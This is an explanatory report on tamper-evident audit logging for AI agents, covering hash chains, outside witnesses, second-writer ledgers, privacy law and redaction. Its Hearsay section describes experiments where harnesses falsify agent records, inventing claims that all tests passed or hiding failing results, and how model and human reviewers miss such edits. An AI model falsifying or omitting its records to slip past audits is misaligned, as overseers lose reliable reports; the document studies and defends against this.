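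When two events look unrelated, the investigator should conclude only that the log contains no link between them. How strongly this suggests that the events are unrelated depends on which channels the log covers, so the operator should keep a list of those channels. The evidence is stronger if the operator also blocks channels the log doesn't cover, for example by allowing agents to write only to stores that save a version number and the writer's identity.

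### Agents that belong to different companies

Now suppose that Y belongs to a separate payment company. A trace header can travel between companies as easily as within one, but the W3C standard allows the receiver to discard the incoming identifiers and start a new trace. Companies have good reason to do this at the edge of a secure network, where outsiders could otherwise send in identifiers of their choice. If the payment company doesn't record the old identifier beside the new one, the connection between the two traces is lost.

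A shared gateway like the one Mishra and colleagues built is one way around this, because it preserves the delegation identifiers. The gateway covers only the calls that pass through it, and both companies have to trust whoever runs it. It also wouldn't show that Y had read a file inside the payment company.

A common format makes the records easier to combine, but Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can still mean different things. At one company, "approved" may mean that a person agreed, while at another it may mean that an automatic check found no problem. FOAP, a system they review, uses a language model to convert records from different sources into a common form while keeping the originals. In a test, the prototype succeeded less often as the records became more varied. Converting logs after an incident is therefore a poor substitute for agreeing beforehand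 on what the fields mean.

Proposals for agent identifiers address a different part of the problem, which is identifying agents and their owners. The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed would tell a service which agent it is dealing with. Shah and Kathrotia mention a national system that links each agent to a verified legal owner. Two public agencies hold separate parts of the information, and anyone who wants to identify an owner must legally compel both to release their parts. A supplier with a complaint could use such a system to find out whom to ask, but would still depend on the owner having kept a record of the job.

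There is good evidence that links can work across organisations in simpler settings. Separately run web services already pass trace headers to each other, and the Consolidated Audit Trail links reports from many brokers, which a regulator can compel them to file. The evidence for agents is weaker. Bollig's method runs inside one framework, and Shah and Kathrotia tested their records in software they had written. A better test would have two companies reconstruct a disputed job from their separate logs, but neither system appears to have been tested this way.

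Two companies can agree on a small set of fields for each handover: a random job identifier, the identifier of the sender's step, the permissions granted, and a hash of the content exchanged. Each company logs these fields alongside its own identifiers. A random number reveals almost nothing about either company's business, so these fields should be easier to negotiate than access to prompts or full logs.

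If one company refuses even to accept a job identifier, both can hash every message and compare the hashes after an incident. The hashes won't match if any program in between changes the text, even by a space. Someone who sees the hash of a short message can also discover the message by hashing likely texts until one matches. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can compute it without a secret key, but the companies then have to share the key.

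For the supplier payment, the agreement would also have to require the payment company to record which version of the file Y read, because without that entry R's mistake would look like Y's.

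## Who writes the record, and how it can be checked

Suppose P told Y to pay only from version 6 of the supplier file, the approved one. In that case, Y exceeded its authority by reading version 7, and the entry that shows this is in the payment company's own log. The company has a reason to change that entry, delete it, or never write it. Under certain conditions, cryptography can expose a change or a deletion, but it can't expose that an entry was never written.

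### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each record to the one before it. Take three records from Y's log:

- r₁: Y receives the task, with an instruction to pay from version 6
- r₂: Y reads version 7
- r₃: Y pays the invoice

The harness computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

h₁ = H(r₁)

h₂ = H(r₂ ‖ h₁)

h₃ = H(r₃ ‖ h₂)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. An auditor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If someone has changed r₂ to "Y reads version 6", the auditor gets a different h₂ and therefore a different h₃.

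However, anyone who can edit the log can also recompute h₂ and h₃, and the altered log will then pass. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing h₃ with a copy of the original. A hash chain therefore proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records up to a given hash, provided the auditor got that hash from somewhere the editor couldn't reach. If the company also signs the hashes, an intruder without its key can't sign a recomputed chain, but the company still can.

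### Merkle trees

To check r₂ against h₃, the auditor also needs every record after r₂. In a log of a million records this is slow, and it shows the auditor a lot of unrelated business. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs until only one is left, which is the root. For the same three records:

1. Hash each record: a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃).
2. Combine the hashes in pairs. Since c has no partner, one common method pairs it with itself: p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ c).
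3. Combine the results to get the root: M = H(p ‖ q).

To prove that r₂ belongs to the batch, the company hands over r₂, a and q. The auditor hashes r₂, combines the result with a to get p, combines p with q, and compares the outcome with M. The auditor never sees r₁ or r₃. A proof for a batch of N records needs about log₂ N extra hashes, which is about 10 for 1,000 records and 20 for a million.

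This proves that r₂ was in the batch when the company fixed the root, but not that r₂ is true or that the batch is complete. Because c pairs with itself, a batch with r₃ twice would have the same root, so the auditor should get the number of records along with the root.

### What an outside witness adds

Both methods need a copy of a hash that the company can't change. A witness, a party the company doesn't control, can provide one by regularly storing the number of records and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for agents, explains why the package's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to offer a witness service. A company can delete an embarrassing day from its log and recompute the chain, and the log will still look consistent. But if a witness stored the number 3 and the hash h₃ at noon, the company can't later present a log with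 only two records, or one with a different r₂.

A witness exposes only the removal of records it has already counted. If the harness never wrote r₂, the witness would have stored a count of 2 and a valid hash. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in presenting the witness as the answer to missing records in general.

| What happened to r₂ | Chain kept by the company | Chain with an outside witness | Separate record kept by another party |
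| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edited it without recomputing the hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The company edited it and recomputed the hashes after the witness's visit | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The company did the same before the witness's visit | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The harness wrote a false version number | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The harness never wrote it | Missed | Missed | Detected |

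The last column assumes that the other party could observe Y reading the file and recorded it correctly.

Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a log on four levels: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. The scale only rates protection against changes made after an entry is written, so a harness that signs a false entry still reaches the top level. False entries occur in practice, for example in the transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

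### Records with a single writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it itself, and one of these added its own checksum. The other thirteen kept nothing similar.

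A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. People re-checked some of the audit's other results but not this one. The sample also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so commercial systems may do better.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would help. They added one to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model had never made, that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records because aider had computed the hashes from the false text.

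SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, lost information without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or uses an argument that SWE-agent doesn't allow, the harness rejects the reply and requests another, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls had no effects, but they are the kind of evidence that was missing in the email case.

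The problem depends on the combination of harness and model. With Claude Sonnet 5, only 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records had misleading entries or gaps. Across all 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A company could therefore test its logging, switch models, and start losing records without changing the harness.

### How well readers notice a false record

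Reading the record carefully is a poor substitute for a check. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each, removing, rewriting or inventing an item. They refined their method until a model that saw both copies side by side could hardly tell which one they had altered. The readers then saw one copy at a time:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
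| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but raised too many false alarms to be useful. Among the readers with low false-alarm rates, Sonnet did best, but it missed half of the alterations. Cruder alterations would probably be easier to spot.

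The same models were good at identifying the software fault the agent had worked on. They named it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs when given the record, compared with 17% or less when given only the final code. A convincing explanation of the fault is therefore little evidence that the record is complete. The models also overstated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. Sonnet classified 87% of the passages it cited as having such support, while a mechanical check found it for 69%. The gap was 55 percentage points for Gemini and 46 for DeepSeek.

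The wording of the question made a large difference. When Dai and colleagues asked Sonnet what had happened in the 14 runs with the invented test report, every answer quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report. When they asked whether the record was a faithful account, Sonnet flagged all 14 as unfaithful. Investigators should therefore ask directly whether a record is faithful, though this won't help with omissions. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

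### Comparing the record with a second writer's ledger

To remedy this, Dai and colleagues added a second writer, which kept its own ledger of the run outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so they recorded both. One program passed requests to the model and logged every request and reply. Another logged which processes started and which files changed. In the strictest test, the harness had no access to the ledger and could reach the model only through the first program.

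A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. It flagged anything that appeared only in the ledger as an omission. If something appeared only in the record, the program flagged it as an addition or a rewrite, unless it was on a short list of text that a harness may legitimately write itself.

For the strictest test, they fixed all the rules before making 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. (It did report omissions in 15 of the clean records, all of them tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.)

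In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Adding exemptions after reading the records cut the false alarms to one. An operator who applies the method to a new harness will probably see many false alarms until the list of exemptions is extended.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it try to add 100 fabrications to records undetected. The comparison caught all 65 that contained new wording. It missed the other 35, which repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it only checked whether the sentence had ever occurred. A stricter rule, which let each occurrence count only once, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round but flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

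A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, a modified harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result as the record. The process log revealed the change because it held the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. Checking the process log exposed all 11 runs in which the harness had altered the result and flagged none of 14 ordinary ones.

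The second writer adds fairly little overhead. The logging program added about one millisecond to a typical model call, and the ledger needs about 1.08 times the storage of the record. The paper's own version used 2.78 times the record's storage, largely because some harnesses rewrite the whole record at every step and the program saved each rewrite.

The operator still controls the ledger and could rewrite it. The provider that hosts the model may have copies of the calls, which the operator can't change. For the 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so an operator can't assume every call will have a copy.

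### What the study leaves open for several agents

The runs in *Hearsay* involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, five harnesses and one operator, and the paper describes no run with several agents. The lack of runs with several agents matters because the comparison doesn't check the prompts a harness writes, and a harness often delivers one agent's message to another as part of a prompt. A harness that changed P's instruction from "version 6" to "the current version" on its way to Y could pass the comparison. The ledger would contain both P's output and the text Y received, so a further rule could compare them, but someone would have to write and test that rule.

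The ledger can also miss approvals. When a person clicks "approve" in the harness's own interface, the click may not pass through the model or start a process that the ledger would record. A separate approval service could keep its own record of who approved what.

Separate logs may also have the same writer. If one harness runs P, R and Y, their three logs may agree perfectly and still be wrong, because one program wrote them all.

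### Recording an action before it happens

A program that sits between the model and its tools can log each request before the tool runs. The entry then exists even if the action crashes the harness, and blocked attempts leave a record too. Nian and colleagues report measurements of one such program, Aegis, which checks each tool call against a policy and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis signs its records and links them in a hash chain.

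Over 1,000 calls, the whole procedure took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of that time. The delay doesn't include the time a person takes to approve a held call. Aegis was better at recording which agent made a call than at recording who had given that agent the task, so the delegation chain still needs the additional fields for linked records.

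The cryptography itself costs even less. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside anchor (a published hash that the operator can't change afterwards). Their recorder works as follows:

1. For each action, it writes an event with eight parts: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent used, the versions of the code, and the delegation.
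2. It converts the event to a standard sequence of bytes. Otherwise two programs could store the same facts in a different order and get different hashes.
3. It stores the contents separately and puts only their hash and some basic data in the chain. This separation also makes it easier to erase personal data later.
4. After each batch, of 100 events in most of the tests, it computes a Merkle root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch: Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). If a whole batch disappears, the next one no longer fits.
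5. It publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain.

Recording one event in the protected, structured log took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that anchoring 100,000 events on a low-fee blockchain would cost $2.30. These overheads are a weak reason to leave a log unprotected. The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

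They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With the hash chain alone, the recorder detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last event, because each event held only the hash of the one before it, so no event held the last one's hash. Adding Merkle roots let the recorder detect those too. Neither method could detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two different continuations of the same log and shows each to a different person. Comparing each continuation with the published roots exposed every fork. These tests confirm that the construction works as intended, but they give little evidence about how real attackers would behave.

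Someone who takes over the recorder's computer can still rewrite any entries it has not yet published. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, that is up to 100 seconds of activity. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that completeness is not a goal, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid logging it. An operator who keeps the reasoning in a restricted store would have to protect that store separately.

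### PeerReview, in which computers check one another

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, addressed the problem of missing entries for networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer signs its messages and keeps a tamper-evident log of those it sends and receives. Other computers act as its witnesses, and they do more than store a hash. *TNIC* (2025), which adapts the system to trusted network hardware, describes how they check a log:

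1. A computer that receives a message forwards it to the sender's witnesses, who make sure that it appears in the sender's log.
2. Each witness regularly requests the entries that the computer has added since the last check.
3. The witness runs a correct copy of the computer's software on those entries, starting from the last state it has checked.
4. If the copy would have sent different messages, the signed log itself is evidence that the computer broke the rules.

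A computer can leave a sent message out of its own log, but it can't remove the message from the receiver's log or take back its signature. The system designed by Haeberlen and colleagues is guaranteed to eventually detect any fault that affects a correct computer and link it to the computer responsible. It also guarantees that a correct computer can defend itself against a false accusation. For the method to work, at least one member of each group of a computer and its witnesses must behave correctly.

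If every computer checked every other, the work would grow with the square of the number of computers. *PeerReview* therefore allows witnesses to check logs at random. It also assigns witnesses by a fixed rule based on hashes, which makes it harder for a computer to pick colluding witnesses.

Signed messages and linked logs would work for agents too, but replay is a problem because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A witness could instead take the model's recorded replies as given and replay only the harness. In the payment example, this would show whether Y's harness carried out the tool call that the model requested. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing multi-agent systems, instead records the source of the variation by logging the random seed and a hash of the model, an idea it takes from an earlier system that logged random choices. If another company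 hosts the model, that company would have to supply both.

A witness can't tell even from an exact replay whether the model made a reasonable decision. PeerReview compares a computer's behavior with that of software that is correct by definition, and no such software exists for most of an agent's tasks.

### Who could be the second writer between companies

Haeberlen and colleagues also pointed out, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, that organisations in a shared network may be competitors and reluctant to share information. The same is true of companies whose agents work together. Several parties could keep the second record, and each of them sees something different:

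| Second writer | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other company | The messages and requests that passed between the two | It is a party to the dispute |
| A tool or file provider | The requests that reached its service | It sees only its own service |
| The model provider | The text that went to and from the model | It may not keep every call, and its own model may be at fault |
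| A shared gateway | Everything that passes through it | Both companies have to trust whoever runs it |
| A timestamping service or public log | That a hash existed at a certain time | It can't tell whether the record behind the hash is true |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) has the company that receives a request write the log. Each entry records an allowed action with the requesting agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. The company signs each entry, which makes it difficult to alter later. This arrangement protects the receiving company better than the sender, who may have no proof of a request that the receiving company leaves out.

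Two companies can fix this by each signing a receipt for every message they receive. The receipt contains a hash of the message, and the sender keeps the receipt in its log. If no receipt arrives, the sender logs that and stops the job. The companies also regularly exchange their record counts and latest hashes, so each acts as a witness for the other without seeing its prompts or customers' data. Both could still agree to leave out the same exchange, but this is unlikely when they have opposing interests.

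They seldom need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties choose one in advance, and companies with a contract can make that choice when they sign it. Public anchoring makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers.

Receipts cover only what passes between the companies, so they wouldn't show which version of the supplier file Y used. If the file stays on the first company's servers, that company's file store can record that Y fetched version 7, regardless of what the payment company logs. The model provider's copy of the call, if it still exists, could show whether Y's prompt contained the wrong account number.

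## Keeping personal data out of the log without losing its use

Every extra record that helps an auditor check an agent's log also contains another copy of someone's personal data. A company can remove that data, disguise it or restrict access to it, but each method makes some of an investigator's questions harder or impossible to answer.

### What an agent's log exposes

In the recruitment example, three agents at two companies send, check and rank job applications. One application might contain a phone number, a reference from a former manager, and a sentence saying that the applicant took a year off because of illness. If the harnesses log full prompts and tool calls, all of this may end up in all three agents' logs.

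The former manager never used an agent and probably doesn't know that the log exists. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's logs may count as personal data merely because the agent had access to files that identify people. Users also reveal a lot about themselves. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists files, credentials, memories, searches and payment information among the things people entrust to the company.

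Credentials pose a different risk, because anyone who finds a password in a logged tool call can use it. Deleting the password from a tamper-evident log afterwards would show up as tampering, so the harness should replace it with a label such as "register key 4" before writing the entry. An investigator can then still tell which credential the agent used.

Combining several agents' records can reveal facts that no single record contains. Suppose an employee's calendar agent keeps every Thursday morning free, and the expenses agent pays for a taxi to the same hospital each Thursday. Neither log records an illness, but someone who reads both could infer one. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly get the same special protection as data that reveal it directly. Technical limits on combining records this way hardly exist yet. *Authorization Architectures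 for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unresolved gaps in controlling what agents may do.

Investigators already lack some evidence because logs are sensitive. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out material such as an agent's chain of thought.

### Record-keeping duties and data protection law

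The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, limits these logs. A company must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. It may keep only the data it needs for that purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. People can also ask the company to erase their data.

The right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law requires the company to keep the data, or where someone needs the data for a legal claim. The AI Act's logging duty can therefore justify keeping some personal data about a rejected applicant. But Article 12 of the Act doesn't specify what most logs must contain, so the company still has to justify each field. If it saves every prompt in full, a regulator could ask why a redacted copy would not have been enough.

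Most agents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, so their operators can't rely on the Act. They would usually have to rely on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests, which means weighing their reasons for keeping the log against the interests of the people in it. The limit on purposes also applies after an operator has collected the data. A manager who used an audit trail to rank employees by how often their agents fail would need a separate justification, because that is a new purpose.

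Replacing names with codes seldom exempts a log from the GDPR. The regulation calls this pseudonymisation, and the data remains personal as long as someone can reasonably link the codes back to people. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the same coded data may be personal for a company that can reverse the codes, but not for a recipient that realistically cannot. A company could therefore give an outside auditor a coded log with fewer legal complications, though its own copy would still be covered by the regulation.

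### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A copyright case in New York made this conflict a practical problem for millions of people who weren't parties to the case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers filed similar suits. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. But OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, so some of the evidence was disappearing.

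In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so in its later responses. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

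For Europeans, this created a conflict between two legal duties. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only those under EU or member state law, so it did not cover an order from a New York court, although the exception for legal claims might have applied. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) stated that the company was complying because it had to follow the law, and that it was appealing the order.

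The order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or the model's answers. This protected them better than a promise to delete the data later, since a court can't make a company preserve what it never recorded. But OpenAI's records also couldn't help these customers if one of their agents caused harm.

The two sides agreed to end the preservation duty, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to web domains the publishers had chosen.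 According to OpenAI, only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

By then the parties were also fighting over which logs the publishers could read. OpenAI kept tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The court refused, partly because conversations without copying were also relevant to OpenAI's defence. An auditor similarly needs logs of ordinary runs, because logs of failures alone don't show how often an agent fails.

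On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to hand over all 20 million logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected the argument that this would invade users' privacy. The court relied on the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting access.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). This time the two sides first had to agree on how to de-identify them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI lawsuits, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had kept deleting logs in breach of the preservation order. OpenAI denied this in August (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The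 copyright case was still awaiting a ruling in November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### Redaction

Redaction replaces personal data with a blank or a label. A program scans each entry before the harness writes it. The program uses fixed patterns to find things like card numbers, and often uses a language model to find names and descriptions.

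A label such as "[phone number]" preserves more evidence than a blank. In the email case, the label would show that the email contained a phone number, but not whose it was. The complaint is justified if the number belonged to another customer, but not if it belonged to the recipient, and the log would be identical in both cases.

Redaction programs also make mistakes. One that finds 99% of identifying details will leave 10,000 of them in a log that contains a million. A stricter program misses fewer details but removes more of the evidence, as happened with the 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

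OpenAI first produced those conversations in December 2025, after an AI tool had redacted them. The publishers' motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026) reports more than 19 billion redactions, and quotes Wang as calculating over a thousand per log and calling the data "unusable". The motion is one side's account, but *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) also reports that Wang told OpenAI to redo the redactions quickly and more lightly. According to the motion, OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026.

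*OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a summary of the filings by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the redactions hid the names of news outlets and journalists' bylines, which the publishers needed to find their own articles. This secondhand account should be treated with some caution, but it is plausible because a program that removes people's names would also remove bylines. The designer therefore has to consider what investigators will need to find out when choosing the redaction rules.

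A redaction is permanent if the company has kept no other copy. For actions that someone might later contest, it is safer to keep the original unredacted in a restricted store and redact only the copies that leave it.

### Hashes and keyed hashes

The same phone number always gives the same hash, so an investigator can tell that two entries concern the same number without seeing it.

Unfortunately, there are not many phone numbers. Ten digits allow 10¹⁰ combinations, or 10 billion. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can therefore try them all in

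10¹⁰ / 10⁹ = 10 seconds.

A computer that has hashed every possible phone number can then look up every hashed phone number in the log. A single modern graphics card can compute these hashes quickly with common hash functions. Dates of birth, postcodes and most customer numbers have even fewer possible values than phone numbers.

Some systems add a random value, the salt, to each number before hashing it. Two entries about the same person then no longer match, and if the salt is stored beside the hash in the log, an attacker still needs only ten seconds per entry. A deliberately slow hash function helps more. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, one processor would take about 32 years to try every number, but 10,000 rented processors would take only 28 hours.

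Plain hashes are more useful for long texts that nobody could guess. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small logging library that can record a hash of each request and response, along with timing and an optional short preview. If a customer later produces an email, the investigator can hash it and check whether it is the one the agent sent. If nobody has kept the email, the investigator can't learn anything about its contents from the hash.

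For phone numbers and other guessable values, a keyed hash is much safer, since nobody can test guesses without the key. The harness calculates

tag = HMAC(K, phone number),

where K is the key and HMAC is a standard way of mixing a key into a hash. When an applicant complains, the keyholder calculates the tag for that applicant's number, and the investigator retrieves the matching entries. The customer codes in the securities audit trail serve much the same purpose.

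Anyone who has the key can repeat the ten-second search, so a separate service should hold the key, limit the number of lookups and record each one. The tags also reveal patterns. Even without the key, a reader can see, for example, that one person contacted the company forty times in a week, and might guess who it was.

### Encrypting fields and destroying the key

Hashing is no help when an investigator needs to read the text. Encryption keeps the text readable to the right people, and it also allows a company to erase data from a log it can't edit:

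1. The harness creates a random key for each applicant and keeps it outside the log.
2. It encrypts the applicant's personal details with that key. Timestamps, tool names, versions and permissions stay readable.
3. The hash chain covers the encrypted text.
4. When the company has to erase the applicant's data, it destroys the key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the chain still verifies, but nobody can read the details.

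Until the company destroys the key, an authorised investigator can answer any question they could answer with the full log. After that, the log still shows which agent acted, under which permissions and in what order, but not what the application contained, so nobody can check whether the agent misread it.

The method works only if every copy of the key is deleted, including those in backups. A leftover hash of the original text can also reveal the text if it was a short, guessable phrase such as "not confirmed". The harness should therefore hash the encrypted version, or add a random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value together with the text.

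Erasure is harder when a message is about several people. Suppose a note compares two applicants, and one of them asks for erasure. If either applicant's key can open the note, destroying one key leaves it readable. If both keys are needed to open the note, destroying one also destroys evidence that the other applicant may want to use. The harness can reduce the problem by storing facts about each person separately, but much of what agents write is free text that mentions several people together.

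### Splitting access

Access controls determine who can read which parts of the log, without altering the log itself. Chan and colleagues suggest varying the level of detail and the number of records each reader can see. A reader might see only statistics, records without names, or records with names. They might have access to every record, only the results of an approved search, or only particular records for which they can show a compelling reason. When an investigation concerns a specific user, an independent adjudicator could decide whether to release the user's name.

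The log can be built around this separation. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, the main audit trail contains hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs under stricter control. The system can also record each export of evidence as an event, so a later auditor can see who looked at whose data.

A company can also make it impossible for any one person to open the restricted store. Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, splits a key s into shares. The company picks a random number a and gives each of three parties one point on the line

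f(x) = s + ax (mod p),

where p is a prime number and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Take s = 7, a = 3 and p = 11. The values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 5. Any two parties can work out the line and recover the 7. A single party learns nothing, because lines through its one point lead to every possible value of s. Real keys use much larger numbers. The three parties could be the company, a representative of its staff and an outside auditor.

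An auditor who may only request searches depends on whoever runs them. The publishers claim that OpenAI told the court it had no tool for searching its logs, and that a witness later revealed that it did. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its abilities. An audit agreement should name the search tools and let the auditor test them on records with known contents. Even then, an auditor can search only for things they have thought of, and an investigation may begin without a clear suspicion.

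### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Two newer methods allow an auditor to get an answer about a log without reading it.

The first uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's memory from the computer's owner. The processor signs a statement identifying the running program. A service that holds the log's decryption key checks the statement and releases the key only to the approved program. That program might then answer "Did any email contain this applicant's phone number?" with a yes or no.

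This works for any question that can be written as a program, which in principle includes asking a language model to read the log. But the investigator can't browse the log and can't easily check a surprising answer. The hardware is also weakest against the operator who owns the machine, who may be the person an auditor trusts least. In late 2025, several research groups defeated Intel's and AMD's protections with devices that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory.

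A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It convinces the auditor that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Y, the payment agent from the supplier example, may pay up to €1,000, and it pays €800. The harness logs a commitment to the amount, which works like a sealed envelope because it hides the number but prevents anyone from changing it later. The company then has to prove that the sealed amount is within the limit, which it can do as follows:

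1. It subtracts the amount from the limit: 1,000 − 800 = 200.
2. It writes the difference in binary, as a sum of powers of two: 200 = 128 + 64 + 8.
3. It commits to each binary digit, and proves that each one is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference.

If Y had paid €1,200, the difference would be −200, which no sum of this kind could equal. The auditor learns that the payment was within the limit, but not that it was €800. Such proofs can be as small as about 700 bytes.

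The method suits questions about permissions, because the rule is exact and the relevant fields are numbers and identifiers. It can't show why the agent made the payment or whether an email was misleading. Proving that a large model produced a particular output is possible in principle, but takes far more computation than running the model. The proof also doesn't establish that the harness committed to the true amount, which the auditor would need to check against the bank's record.

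### Summaries of many runs

An operator often wants to know what its agents do in general, and nobody needs to read individual runs for that. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, produces such an overview of conversations with the company's Claude models:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. A program groups conversations with similar summaries.
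3. A model writes a title and a description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for private information.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. When Anthropic ran it on a million real conversations, the most common use was developing web and mobile applications. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, so an investigator reading them one by one would probably have missed the network. Anthropic could remove the accounts only because it still had records that identified them.

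The same approach could help with agents. In the earlier example, a support agent gave generic advice whenever a lookup failed. A group of similar runs would reveal this pattern even if no customer had complained, but it would not show whether a particular customer's run belonged to the group.

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions and on the minimum group size, and neither is a mathematical guarantee. For example, someone with enough accounts could try to create conversations similar to one person's until the group was large enough to appear.

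Differential privacy gives such a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two logs that differ only in whether they include one person's records. An analysis M that adds random noise is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S].

No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the person's records as without them, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

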